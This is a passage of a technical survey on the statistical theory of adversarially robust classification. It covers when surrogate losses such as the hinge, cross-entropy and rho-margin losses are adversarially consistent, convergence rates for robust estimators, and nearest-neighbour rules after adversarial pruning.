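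The optimal rates are also worst cases over all attack sets. For a particular class and attack, the required number of examples can be much smaller, for example when the attacker can replace any input with any other. The dimension from 2022 determines this number up to logarithmic factors, but computing it means checking every way of directing the edges of a possibly infinite graph. Montasser and colleagues proposed a simpler candidate, the largest $n$ for which the graph has a finite part where each of the $n$ examples in every dataset has at least one edge. Without an attack, this candidate equals the VC dimension, but it is still unknown whether it determines the required number of examples under a fixed attack.

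## Which surrogate losses lead to a robust classifier

The sample-size guarantees for robust ERM assume a learner that can minimise the number of adversarial errors. This is NP-hard for most hypothesis classes, as Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) point out in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. Training therefore replaces the error count with the adversarial surrogate risk

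$$R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\phi\big(yf(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ is a real-valued score. The classifier predicts positive when the score is above 0 and negative otherwise. The loss $\phi$ is continuous and non-increasing, and tends to 0 for large positive arguments.

Without an attack, most common losses are safe substitutes. The learner can choose the score at each location separately, so it is enough to study one location. If a share $s$ of the examples there are positive, the lowest expected loss is

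$$m_\phi(s)=\inf_t\big\{s\,\phi(t)+(1-s)\,\phi(-t)\big\}.$$

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* proves that a loss is consistent in the ordinary sense exactly when $m_\phi(s)<\phi(0)$ for every share $s$ other than 1/2. This means that a score of 0 is never optimal where one label is more likely than the other. The hinge and logistic losses both meet this condition.

The learner cannot choose the scores at nearby locations independently, because an attacker can move an input from one location to another. Scores just above and just below 0 have nearly the same surrogate loss but give opposite labels, and the attacker needs only one location within reach that has the wrong label.

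### A counterexample for convex losses

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. An example shows why. Let positives and negatives be equally likely and both uniform on a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The score $f_n$ is $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it is $-1/n$.

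Every point of the ball is within $\varepsilon$ of the centre, so the attacker can move any positive example to the centre, where it is labelled negative. The attacker can also move a negative example at the centre slightly away from it, and leave all other negatives in place. Every example is then misclassified, so the adversarial error is 1 for every $n$. A constant prediction has adversarial error 1/2, which is optimal.

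The surrogate risk can be close to its minimum despite this failure. The worst loss on every example is $\phi(-1/n)$, which for the hinge is $1+1/n$. The two labels are equally likely everywhere, so every score has hinge risk of at least 1, even without an attack. At $n=100$ the adversarial hinge risk is 1.01, within one per cent of its minimum, while the error is twice the optimum. Giving a small ball around the centre the score $-1/n$ has the same effect, so the failure does not depend on the centre having probability zero.

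### The condition on the loss

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this is the only way in which consistency can fail for every distribution at once. A loss is adversarially consistent for all distributions exactly when

$$m_\phi\big(\tfrac12\big)=\inf_t\ \tfrac12\big(\phi(t)+\phi(-t)\big)<\phi(0).$$

Unlike the ordinary condition, the adversarial condition requires that a score of 0 not be optimal where the labels are equally likely. No convex loss meets this requirement, because convexity makes the average of $\phi(t)$ and $\phi(-t)$ at least $\phi(0)$, so a score of 0 is optimal there.

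For the hinge, the average is 1 for all $t$ between −1 and 1 and larger elsewhere, so its minimum is $\phi(0)=1$. The $\rho$-margin loss is the ramp loss from earlier sections, $\min(1,\max(0,1-t/\rho))$. It also has $\phi(0)=1$, but its average at $t=\rho$ is 1/2, because the loss is 0 for one label and 1 for the other.

| Loss | $\phi(0)$ | Smallest average | Consistent for all distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
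| Hinge, $\max(0,1-t)$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic, $\ln(1+e^{-t})$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{t})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{t-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| $\rho$-margin | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

Nonconvexity alone does not make a loss consistent, as the sigmoid shows. When the two labels are equally likely, its average is 1/2 at every score, so scores near 0 incur no more loss than others. Shifting the curve to the right makes the average loss higher near 0 than at scores farther away. Meunier and colleagues had conjectured that such shifted losses are consistent, and the theorem confirmed it.

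In the counterexample, $f_n$ has a $\rho$-margin risk of 1, while a constant score of $\rho$ has risk 1/2. Minimising this loss therefore rules out the sequence $f_n$.

### How the minimax theorem enters the proof

The proof turns the adversarial problem into an ordinary one on altered data. Let $Q$ be the distribution after an attack that is optimal for $\phi$ when the attacker moves first. Let $f_n$ now be any scores whose adversarial surrogate risk tends to its minimum, $R^*_{\phi,\varepsilon}$. Then

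$$R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f_n)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\phi(yf_n(x))\big]\ \ge\ R^*_{\phi,\varepsilon}.$$

The left inequality holds because the attack that produces $Q$ stays within the radius, so it cannot give $f_n$ a higher surrogate risk than the worst attack does. The right inequality follows from the minimax theorem for surrogate losses, which implies that no score has a surrogate risk below $R^*_{\phi,\varepsilon}$ under $Q$. Since the left side tends to the right side, both gaps tend to zero. The scores $f_n$ therefore come close to minimising the ordinary surrogate risk under $Q$, and $Q$ comes close to being a worst attack on them.

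A loss that meets the adversarial condition is also consistent without an attack, so the error of $f_n$ under $Q$ tends to the lowest possible error under $Q$. That limit is at most the lowest adversarial error, by the minimax theorem for errors. The remaining step is to show that a worst attack on $f_n$ does not cause many more errors than $Q$ does.

This step needs the condition $m_\phi(1/2)<\phi(0)$, which guarantees an interval $[-c,c]$ in which every score has an expected loss at least a fixed amount above the minimum, whatever the share of positives. The scores $f_n$ can therefore lie in this interval only on a vanishing fraction of $Q$. Almost every example that $Q$ leaves correctly classified then has a loss below $\phi(c)$, which is less than $\phi(0)$. If the attacker could instead move such an example to a point that $f_n$ misclassifies, its loss would be at least $\phi(0)$. A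 worst attack would raise the loss by at least $\phi(0)-\phi(c)$ on each example that can be moved this way, so there cannot be many of them.

In the counterexample, the attack that leaves all data in place is optimal for the hinge loss, and $f_n$ has error 1/2 under this attack. The attacker can also make $f_n$ misclassify the other half of the examples, which raises the hinge loss on them by only $2/n$.

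### When convex losses still work

In the counterexample, both classes have the same distribution, which is unusual. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* proves that, for data with a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attack is adversarially consistent if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

For a convex loss, a score near 0 is close to optimal only where the labels are close to equally likely. Uniqueness up to degeneracy means that some optimal attack puts no probability on locations where the labels are exactly equally likely. The scores can therefore be near 0 only on a small part of the altered data.

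For two normal distributions with equal variances, convex losses lead to a robust classifier if and only if the radius is less than half the distance between the means. If the distributions instead have the same mean but different variances, convex losses do so at every radius.

They can also fail at every small radius, even on simple data. In Frank's example, inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$, and the label is positive with probability 1/4 for inputs up to 0 and 3/4 above 0. An optimal attack makes the two labels equally likely throughout $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$. Suppose the score is −1 below this band, 1 above it, and alternates between $1/n$ and $-1/n$ inside it, on intervals that shrink as $n$ grows. At radius 0.1, the adversarial hinge risk of this score tends to its minimum of 0.65, but its adversarial error tends to 0.40, while a simple threshold at 0 has an adversarial error of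 0.325.

Changing the cutoff can repair such a classifier. If the learner predicts positive only when the score exceeds 0.5, the alternating scores all give a negative label and the error falls to 0.325. In 2023, Li and Telgarsky proved a bound for convex losses that allows the learner to choose the cutoff.

When the lowest possible adversarial risk is zero, any loss that is consistent without an attack is also consistent under attack, even if the data distribution has no density. This includes all data in which the two classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

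### Bounds on the excess adversarial error

Consistency does not say how small the surrogate risk must be before the error is small. For the $\rho$-margin loss, the answer is as good as one could hope. Its adversarial risk is never below the adversarial error and, as the proof of the minimax theorem for errors showed, has the same minimum. Subtracting this minimum from both gives the bound of Frank and Niles-Weed:

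$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*_\varepsilon\ \le\ R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)-R^*_{\phi,\varepsilon}.$$

Here $R_\varepsilon(f)$ is the adversarial error of $f$ and $R^*_\varepsilon$ is the lowest adversarial error of any classifier. The constant of 1 cannot be improved, because if all examples are positive, a constant score of $-\rho$ has an excess of 1 on both sides of the bound.

The first bounds for general losses came in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. They depend on how close the optimal attack brings the labels to being equally likely. Suppose some attack that is optimal for $\phi$ keeps the share of positives at least $\kappa$ away from 1/2 at almost every location, and $m_\phi(\tfrac12-\kappa)<\phi(0)$. Then

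$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*_\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(f)-R^*_{\phi,\varepsilon}}{\phi(0)-m_\phi(\tfrac12-\kappa)}.$$

An adversarially consistent loss allows $\kappa=0$, so the bound holds for every distribution. For the $\rho$-margin loss, the constant is $2.618/0.5\approx5.24$. Without an attack, the bound lacks the factor of 2.618, so its constant is 2. The direct argument gives a constant of 1, so the general theorem is not tight.

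The factor comes from examples that are classified correctly after the optimal attack but incorrectly after a worst attack. If the score after the optimal attack is far from 0, the worst attack must raise the loss substantially. If the score is close to 0, it is already a poor choice for the altered data. Either way the surrogate risk is too high, and the proof sets the boundary between "far" and "close" so that both cases give the same constant.

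For the hinge, the denominator is $2\kappa$. If the earlier uniform example has a gap of width $2\delta$ between its two halves and $\varepsilon\le\delta$, the optimal attack leaves the data in place, so $\kappa=1/4$ and the constant is again 5.24. Without the gap, the original data still have $\kappa=1/4$, but the optimal attack makes the two labels equally likely near 0, and no bound of this kind can hold. The condition therefore applies to the attacked data, and it is not known which conditions on the original data guarantee it.

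A further theorem covers convex losses whenever the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Let $H(u)$ be the smallest concave function that is at least the probability, under the optimal attack, of a location where the share of positives is within $u$ of 1/2. Let $z$ be the excess adversarial surrogate risk, and let $u$ solve $\phi(0)-m_\phi\big(\tfrac{1+u}{2}\big)=z/6$. For small $z$, the excess adversarial error is at most

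$$6\Big(u+\sqrt{-2e\,H(u)\ln\big(2H(u)\big)}\Big).$$

This tends to 0 with $z$, but slowly. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.5 and −0.5, and a radius of 0.25, the paper's estimate gives $H(u)\le32u$, and the hinge loss gives $u=z/6$. An excess hinge risk of one millionth then guarantees an excess error of at most 0.11. Since the lowest adversarial error is 0.40, the guarantee is no better than the error of 0.5 from a constant prediction. The factor of 6 is an artefact of the proof, and the best possible rate is an open question.

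### Calibration and restricted classes

These theorems let the learner use any measurable function. A second line of work studies learners restricted to a class $H$, such as linear rules. A surrogate loss is $H$-consistent if, for every distribution, any sequence of hypotheses in $H$ whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum over $H$ also has adversarial error approaching its minimum over $H$. $H$-calibration applies the same requirement to each input separately, for every possible probability of a positive label there. Calibration is easier to check, and it is equivalent to consistency for ordinary classification with all measurable functions.

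Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, studied linear rules with weight vectors of length 1 under Euclidean attacks, which lower every margin $yf(x)$ by $\varepsilon$. A calibrated loss must therefore make scores between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ more expensive than scores outside this range, even when the labels are equally likely. No convex loss does so, because $\phi(t)+\phi(-t)$ is always lowest at 0. For a family of bounded losses, they show that calibration holds exactly when

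$$\phi(\varepsilon)+\phi(-\varepsilon)>\phi(t)+\phi(-t)\quad\text{for all } t\in(\varepsilon,1].$$

The sigmoid meets this condition after any shift to the right. In one illustration, 10.4% of examples lay within 0.1 of the boundary of the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss, compared with 1.2% under a shifted ramp loss.

The result also shows that whether a surrogate loss leads to a robust classifier depends on the function class. For these linear rules, adversarial training with the plain sigmoid is the same as ordinary training with a sigmoid shifted by $\varepsilon$. The shifted sigmoid is calibrated for this class, although the plain sigmoid is not adversarially consistent over all measurable functions. Because the weight vector has a fixed length, the learner cannot move all scores towards 0.

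*A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) extended the negative result for convex losses to generalised linear models and networks with one hidden layer. It also showed that taking the maximum of a convex loss over the attack set, as in adversarial training, does not make the loss calibrated for linear and generalised linear models.

Bao and colleagues claimed that their calibrated losses were also consistent, but withdrew the claim in a corrigendum after *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* refuted it. That paper concludes that no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions on the distribution, which seems to contradict the theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed. The two results differ in what the learner may choose and in whether the surrogate includes the attack.

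Minimising the $\rho$-margin loss over a restricted class can select the less robust rule. Suppose the class contains only rules A and B, and all examples are positive. Under the worst attack, A gives every example a score of 0.1, while B gives 80% of them a score of 1 and the rest a score of −1. With $\rho=1$, the $\rho$-margin risk is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. Minimising it selects B, which has adversarial error 0.2, although A makes no errors. If the learner could use any function, it could give every example a score of 1, which would minimise both the surrogate risk and the adversarial error. Awasthi and colleagues show that the $\rho$-margin loss is $H$-consistent when the class contains a function that attains the minimum surrogate risk and some further conditions hold.

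The two approaches agree over all measurable functions. Meunier and colleagues proved that a calibrated loss must be consistent without an attack and must not have its smallest average at 0. For continuous losses, the second requirement is the same as Frank and Niles-Weed's condition. Meunier and colleagues could show only that minimising a suitable loss gives the lowest error against an attacker who moves first, and the later theorem closed this gap.

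They also traced some of the disagreement to how papers treat a score of exactly 0. Several earlier papers counted it as an error for both labels. Under this convention, convex losses fail even without an attack. For example, if an input has both labels equally often, a score of 0 minimises the hinge risk but has error 1 instead of 1/2. The counterexample with the ball avoids this problem because none of its scores is 0.

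Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, replaces these limiting statements with bounds on the excess error over the best in the class. The bounds include a correction called the minimisability gap, which is the lowest risk in the class minus the risk if the best rule could be chosen separately for each input. In the example with two rules, the lowest surrogate risk is 0.20 and choosing the better rule for each input would give 0.18, so the gap is 0.02. Zhong obtains adversarial bounds for the $\rho$-margin loss, but proves that for most hypothesis classes no useful bound exists when the surrogate is the maximum of a convex or sigmoid loss over the attack set.

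### What this means for cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the standard training loss for neural networks, and with two classes it is the logistic loss. Adversarial training with it therefore has no guarantee that holds for all distributions.

A low adversarial cross-entropy still guarantees a low adversarial error rate. Each example misclassified under attack contributes a loss of at least $\phi(0)=\ln2$, so the error rate is at most 1.44 times the cross-entropy for any data distribution and hypothesis class. A population cross-entropy of 0.05, for example, guarantees an error rate of at most 7.2%. Inconsistency matters when the attacker can make the classes overlap, because the lowest cross-entropy is then well above 0 and the bound is weak.

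In that case, the theory for all measurable functions still supports cross-entropy if the data have a density and the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, but the available rate is poor. For small $z$, the logistic loss gives $u\approx\sqrt{z/3}$, compared with $z/6$ for the hinge. In the example with two normal distributions, the excess cross-entropy would have to fall to about $10^{-13}$ to give the same guarantee as an excess hinge loss of one millionth.

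The theory is less favourable for restricted classes, where cross-entropy has no general guarantee even for linear rules. Bao and colleagues do show that convex losses can be calibrated for linear rules if the probability of a positive label stays away from 1/2, but calibration alone does not ensure consistency in such a class.

Switching to the $\rho$-margin loss removes the inconsistency over all measurable functions but makes training harder. The loss is flat for negative margins, so an example misclassified under attack contributes no gradient. Zhong instead derives smooth adversarial variants of a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. In every image-classification setting tested, the resulting algorithm was more accurate than TRADES, a leading adversarial training method, both with and without an attack.

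## When the minimax estimator converges to the best robust classifier

A real learner has only $n$ examples, so a consistent loss alone does not guarantee a robust classifier. Whether the minimax estimator is statistically consistent also depends on how rich the hypothesis class is and on the benchmark that defines the excess risk.

### A fixed class

The easiest benchmark is the lowest adversarial risk in a fixed class. The excess risk of robust ERM over this benchmark is at most twice the uniform deviation $D$, so robust ERM is consistent whenever $D$ tends to zero.

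Linear rules meet this condition for every data distribution. *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Dohmatob, 2024) scales the weights so that the worst attack lowers every margin by exactly $\varepsilon$, and shows that the worst-case errors then have VC dimension at most $4d$. The deviation is therefore of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$, so robust ERM is consistent even if the input dimension $d$ grows with the sample size, provided that $d\log n/n$ tends to zero.

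A vanishing deviation is sufficient for learning but not necessary. In the class with private weak spots, no sample size makes $D$ small for all distributions at once, but a majority vote over robust ERMs approaches the best risk in the class.

### A smoothed error count for linear rules

Minimising the number of adversarial errors is usually intractable, and the surrogate losses in common use can select the wrong linear rule. Dohmatob avoids both problems with a loss that changes as the sample grows. Let $m$ be the margin of an example before the attack. The adversarial 0-1 loss is a step function, equal to 1 for $m\le\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The estimator replaces it with

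$$Q\Big(\frac{m-\varepsilon}{h}\Big),\qquad\text{for example}\quad Q(t)=\frac1{1+e^t},$$

where the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the transition from 1 to 0 and shrinks as $n$ grows.

The earlier example with two rules shows why $h$ must shrink. Under the worst attack, rule A gives every example a margin of 0.1, while rule B gives 80% of them a margin of 1 and the rest a margin of −1. At $h=1$ the smoothed risk is 0.475 for A and 0.361 for B, so the learner picks B, which has adversarial error 0.2. Once $h$ falls below about 0.07, A has the lower smoothed risk. At $h=0.05$, for example, the risk is 0.119 for A and 0.2 for B, so the learner picks A, which makes no errors.

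Smoothing matters only for examples whose margin is within a few bandwidths of $\varepsilon$. Dohmatob therefore assumes that, for every linear rule, the probability of a margin falling in any narrow range is small. This holds if each class has a density. With a small enough bandwidth, the excess adversarial risk over the best linear rule is of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ at every attack radius. This matches the best possible rate without an attack, apart from the logarithm.

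The result does not contradict the theorem that no continuous surrogate is consistent for linear rules on every distribution, because this loss changes with $n$ and the distribution must satisfy a condition. Shrinking the bandwidth $h$ makes the optimisation problem harder, since the curvature of the smoothed risk can grow like $1/h^2$. Dohmatob guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, although in the experiments this point was always the global minimum. In a two-dimensional test with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the shrinking bandwidth reached the lowest adversarial risk, while a fixed bandwidth of 1, which corresponds to the estimator of Bao and colleagues, did not.

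### Networks that grow with the sample

A fixed class may contain no good robust classifier, so Liu and colleagues let the class grow with $n$. They also use a richer benchmark, the lowest adversarial surrogate risk over all functions of smoothness $\alpha\ge1$ (roughly, those with $\alpha$ bounded derivatives) and all networks in the class. The learner minimises the empirical adversarial risk over ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $L$, with a limit $K$ on a product of weight norms. This limit also bounds how fast the output can change with the input.

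For a Lipschitz loss and coordinate-wise attacks, the excess risk is at most a generalisation error plus an approximation error. Up to constants and some logarithmic factors, these are

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\varepsilon}{n}+\frac{WL}{\sqrt n}+n^{-\min(1/2,\,\alpha/d)}}_{\text{generalisation}}\;+\;\underbrace{K^{-\alpha/(d+1)}}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

Larger networks can imitate the best smooth function more closely, but they also fit more of the noise in the sample. Liu and colleagues balance the two errors by letting $K$ grow like $n^{(d+1)/(2d+3\alpha)}$ and $WL$ like $n^{(2d+\alpha)/(4d+6\alpha)}$. The excess risk is then of order

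$$n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}+\varepsilon\,n^{-(d+3\alpha-1)/(2d+3\alpha)},$$

again up to logarithms. Both terms vanish at a fixed radius, so the estimator is consistent for this benchmark.

Convergence can be slow. With 10 inputs and $\alpha=2$, the first term is $n^{-1/13}$, so halving it takes 8,192 times as many examples. With 784 inputs, it takes about $10^{237}$ times as many. Liu and colleagues do not establish whether any estimator can do better in their setting.

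These rates are for the surrogate loss. Liu and colleagues add two assumptions to bound the adversarial error relative to the best measurable classifier. The probability of a positive label must stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2 at every input, and some function in the smooth class must attain the lowest ordinary surrogate risk. For the hinge loss, the second assumption requires a gap between the regions where each label is more likely, because the best score is 1 in one region and −1 in the other, and a function of limited slope cannot jump between them.

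Even under these assumptions, the bound on the excess adversarial error is of order

$$n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}+\varepsilon,$$

up to logarithms. The additional $\varepsilon$ reflects the use of an ordinary benchmark. The smooth function with the lowest ordinary risk can have an adversarial surrogate risk that is higher by a multiple of $\varepsilon$, and more data do not reduce this difference. The theorem therefore proves consistency for the adversarial error only if the radius shrinks to zero. At a fixed radius, convergence of the surrogate risk is not enough for a convex loss unless the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* explains for data with a density.

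### Three points and a hard radius

Kim and Kwon remove the restriction on the class and compare the estimator with the best of all measurable classifiers, including randomised ones. In their three-point example with a hard attack radius, the optimal classifiers and the optimal risk jump together.

Suppose three equally likely classes are at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and an attacker can move each point by up to 1 in $\ell_1$ distance. The only point the attacker can reach from all three is $(0,0)$, so the best attack moves every class there. The optimal risk is 2/3, and every optimal classifier gives each class probability 1/3 at $(0,0)$.

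Moving the third point to $(-1-\tfrac1n,\,0)$ increases its distance from each of the other two to $2+\tfrac1n$, so its attack set no longer meets theirs. For every $n$, the optimal risk is 1/3 and every optimal classifier gives the third class probability 0 at $(0,0)$. These classifiers therefore cannot converge there to an optimal classifier for the original points.

As $n$ grows, the shifted distributions converge weakly to the original one, but their optimal risks and optimal classifiers do not converge to those of the original. Empirical distributions also converge weakly to the population distribution, and the example shows that this alone cannot guarantee consistency. The example does not show that sampling from the three original points would fail, because random sampling changes the observed frequencies of those points but not their positions.

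### A cost that rises with distance

Kim and Kwon obtain convergence by replacing the hard radius with a transport cost. The attacker may move an input any distance, and the attacker's objective is the error minus the average cost. The cost must be continuous, symmetric and strictly convex in the displacement, must eventually grow faster than the distance, and must satisfy a technical condition on its shape. One choice is $(\text{distance}/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$. Moving an example farther than $\varepsilon$ has a cost above 1, the most the attacker can gain from the move. As $p$ grows, the cost of shorter moves tends to zero, so the game approaches the one with a hard radius.

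Two equally likely classes at points a distance $s$ apart illustrate the difference. The attacker's best plan is either to leave everything in place or to move both classes to the midpoint. Moving them causes an error of 1/2 at a cost of $(s/2\varepsilon)^p$, so the optimal penalised risk is

$$\max\big(0,\ \tfrac12-(s/2\varepsilon)^p\big).$$

| Distance between classes, with $\varepsilon=1$ | Hard radius | $p=50$ | $p=10$ | $p=2$ |
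|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.151 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.423 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the hard radius, the risk jumps just above distance 2. With the transport cost, it falls continuously, but more steeply as $p$ increases.

Kim and Kwon prove that if the distributions of a sequence of samples converge weakly to $P$, then some subsequence of the samples' saddle points converges to a saddle point for $P$. In this subsequence, the classifiers converge at each location and the attacks converge as distributions. The full sequence may not converge, because $P$ may have several saddle points and the sample solutions could keep switching between them.

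Their bound on the excess risk is

$$0\le\text{excess penalised risk}\le C\,W_1(P_n,P),$$

where $W_1$ is the order-1 Wasserstein distance and $C$ depends on the cost. The proof uses the same three-part split as the proof for robust ERM. Instead of limiting the hypothesis class, it shows that the worst-case losses of optimal classifiers cannot change faster than a fixed rate with the input. If the inputs have a finite third moment, the expected excess risk is of order $n^{-1/2}$ for one input, $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for two and $n^{-1/d}$ for $d\ge3$.

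If the data lie on a lower-dimensional set, the exponent depends on the dimension of that set and can be better. For a bounded set of dimension 10, halving the bound takes a little over 1,000 times as many examples, however many coordinates each input has.

The benchmark is the lowest penalised risk over all measurable classifiers, not the lowest adversarial risk at a hard radius. The two become close as $p$ grows, but the guarantee also weakens. In the two-point example, the steepest slope of the optimal risk grows in proportion to $p$, so the constant $C$ must grow at least as fast.

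### Central limit theorems and uniqueness

A central limit theorem describes how much the risk varies from sample to sample. Let $V(P)$ be the lowest penalised risk under $P$, and let $V(P_n)$ be the value the learner computes from the sample. Kim and Kwon's first theorem states that

$$\sqrt n\,\big(V(P_n)-\mathbb{E}[V(P_n)]\big)\ \to\ \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

in distribution. The variance $\sigma^2$ is that of the penalised worst-case loss of the best classifier on a random example. For large samples, $V(P_n)$ therefore fluctuates as if the learner had known this classifier in advance and only measured its loss. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, and with 10,000 examples the standard deviation of $V(P_n)$ is at most about 0.005.

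This theorem does not give a confidence interval for $V(P)$. On average, $V(P_n)$ is no higher than $V(P)$, because the learner fits the classifier to the same sample used to measure its risk. Kim and Kwon's bounds allow this bias to be of order $n^{-1/d}$, which exceeds the random fluctuation when $d\ge3$.

Their second theorem removes the bias by adding smooth random noise to the inputs. Writing $P^\chi$ and $P_n^\chi$ for the population and the sample after this smoothing, they prove that

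$$\sqrt n\,\big(V(P_n^\chi)-V(P^\chi)\big)$$

also converges to a normal distribution. The noise must have a sufficiently smooth density, and the tails of the data must not be too heavy. The theorem gives the correct centre for the smoothed problem, in which the learner observes each input with added noise, but not for the original one.

Both theorems require a unique optimal potential, a function that here equals 1 minus the penalised worst-case loss for each input and label. Without uniqueness, the limiting variance may not be well defined. Suppose two classes are equally likely and the potential is constant, so its variance is 0. Adding $a$ to the potential for positive examples and subtracting $a$ for negative ones leaves its mean unchanged but raises its variance to $a^2$. Such shifts don't matter in standard optimal transport, where the two samples are independent and have fixed sizes,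 but they do in classification, where a single sample contains both classes and the number of examples in each is random.

Kim and Kwon prove that, for two classes, the potential is unique if both classes have densities and connected supports and the optimal attack does not pair every positive with a negative. The robust classifier is then also unique, except on sets of probability zero. The optimal attack is unique for any number of classes, provided they all have densities and connected supports. In these cases the limit is unique, so the full sequence of sample attacks converges, not just a subsequence. With three or more classes, uniqueness of the potential still has to be assumed.

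### Why ordinary consistency is not enough

Many simple learning methods converge to the Bayes classifier when nobody alters the inputs, but they can fail under attack. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives the example of a histogram rule, which divides the input space into cells and predicts the majority label in each.

Positives are uniform on $[0,\tfrac14)$ and negatives on $(\tfrac12,1]$, with equal probability. The rule repeatedly halves any cell that contains many examples. The cell $[\tfrac14,\tfrac12)$ contains no examples, so it keeps the default negative label. The ordinary error tends to zero, but at radius 0.1 the attacker can move every positive above 0.15 into the empty cell. The adversarial risk is 0.2 for any large sample, while a threshold at 3/8 has adversarial risk 0.

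Noisy labels can cause a larger failure. Suppose inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and each label is positive with probability 0.9. Consider a rule that predicts positive everywhere except in a tiny interval around each negative training example. If the total length of these intervals tends to zero as the sample grows, the ordinary error tends to 0.1, the Bayes risk. But with 10,000 training examples, about 20 of these intervals lie within 0.01 of a typical input, so an attacker with that radius can make the rule misclassify almost every example. The rule's adversarial risk tends to 1, whereas always predicting positive has an adversarial risk of 0.1.

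In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) prove a similar result for regression, where the learner predicts a number. The adversarial risk is the expected value of the largest squared difference between the prediction at an altered input and the true function at the original input. They start from the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide networks, and add a narrow spike of width $n^{-3/d}$. The resulting estimator passes through every noisy training value.

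This interpolator is consistent for smooth target functions that vanish near the edge of the unit cube. It follows the noise only inside the spikes, whose total volume is of order $n\cdot(n^{-3/d})^d=n^{-2}$. The attacker can search all the spikes within radius $\varepsilon$, of which there are about $n\varepsilon^d$, and move the input to the one with the largest noise. For normally distributed noise, the square of the largest value grows like the logarithm of the number of spikes, and the adversarial risk is at least a constant times

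$$\log(n\varepsilon^d).$$

Hou and colleagues prove that the adversarial risk diverges as $n$ grows. They call this risk infinite, but their theorem doesn't show that it is infinite for any particular sample. The lower bound also holds before the fit is exact, once gradient-based training has run for longer than $n^{1+6/d}$ in the paper's time units. At a fixed radius, more data make the estimator better on unaltered inputs but worse under attack.

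### Nearest neighbours after pruning

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, avoids the histogram's problem with empty cells. Suppose the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and the attacker moves an input by at most $\varepsilon-\gamma$, for some small $\gamma>0$. A large sample almost always contains an example of the same class within $\gamma$ of the original input. That example is at most $\varepsilon$ from the altered input, and every example of the other class is more than $\varepsilon+\gamma$ away, so the rule predicts the correct label.

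Under Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's definition of consistency, the learned rule's adversarial risk at radius $\varepsilon-\gamma$ must approach the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier at radius $\varepsilon$, for every $\gamma>0$. The definition uses the smaller radius for the learned rule because, if the classes are exactly $2\varepsilon$ apart, a finite sample may not locate the only boundary that withstands attacks of radius $\varepsilon$.

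When the classes overlap, the nearest-neighbour rule copies noisy labels and becomes as vulnerable as the rule with tiny intervals. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) proposed adversarial pruning as a remedy. The learner removes the fewest training examples needed to leave any two remaining examples with opposite labels more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, then trains on the rest. In the example with 10% negative labels, this removes the scattered negatives.

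For two classes, pruning solves the matching problem from the theory of saddle points on the training sample. It therefore performs robust ERM over all classifiers, and the nearest-neighbour rule extends the solution to new inputs. In the earlier example with four points and radius 0.7, pruning removes either the negative at −1 or the positive at 0.2. Either choice gives a nearest-neighbour rule with the optimal adversarial risk of 1/4.

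Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that pruning followed by a nearest-neighbour rule is consistent, by their definition, for every data distribution on a bounded region. The rule may use one neighbour or any number $k_n$ that grows more slowly than $n$. Kernel rules, which weight training examples by their distance, are also consistent if the weights fall faster than any inverse power of the distance and the bandwidth shrinks to zero.

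In a test of the theory on two interlocking half-moons of points without noise, the adversarial risk at radius 0.1 tended to 0 for the nearest-neighbour rule and to 0.5 for the histogram rule. With noise and pruning, the risk at radius 0.09 was about 0.2 for the nearest-neighbour rule and 0.3 for the histogram rule.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Dohmatob also objects that finding the largest separated subset is NP-hard, but for two classes standard matching algorithms find it in polynomial time, because conflicts only link positives with negatives.

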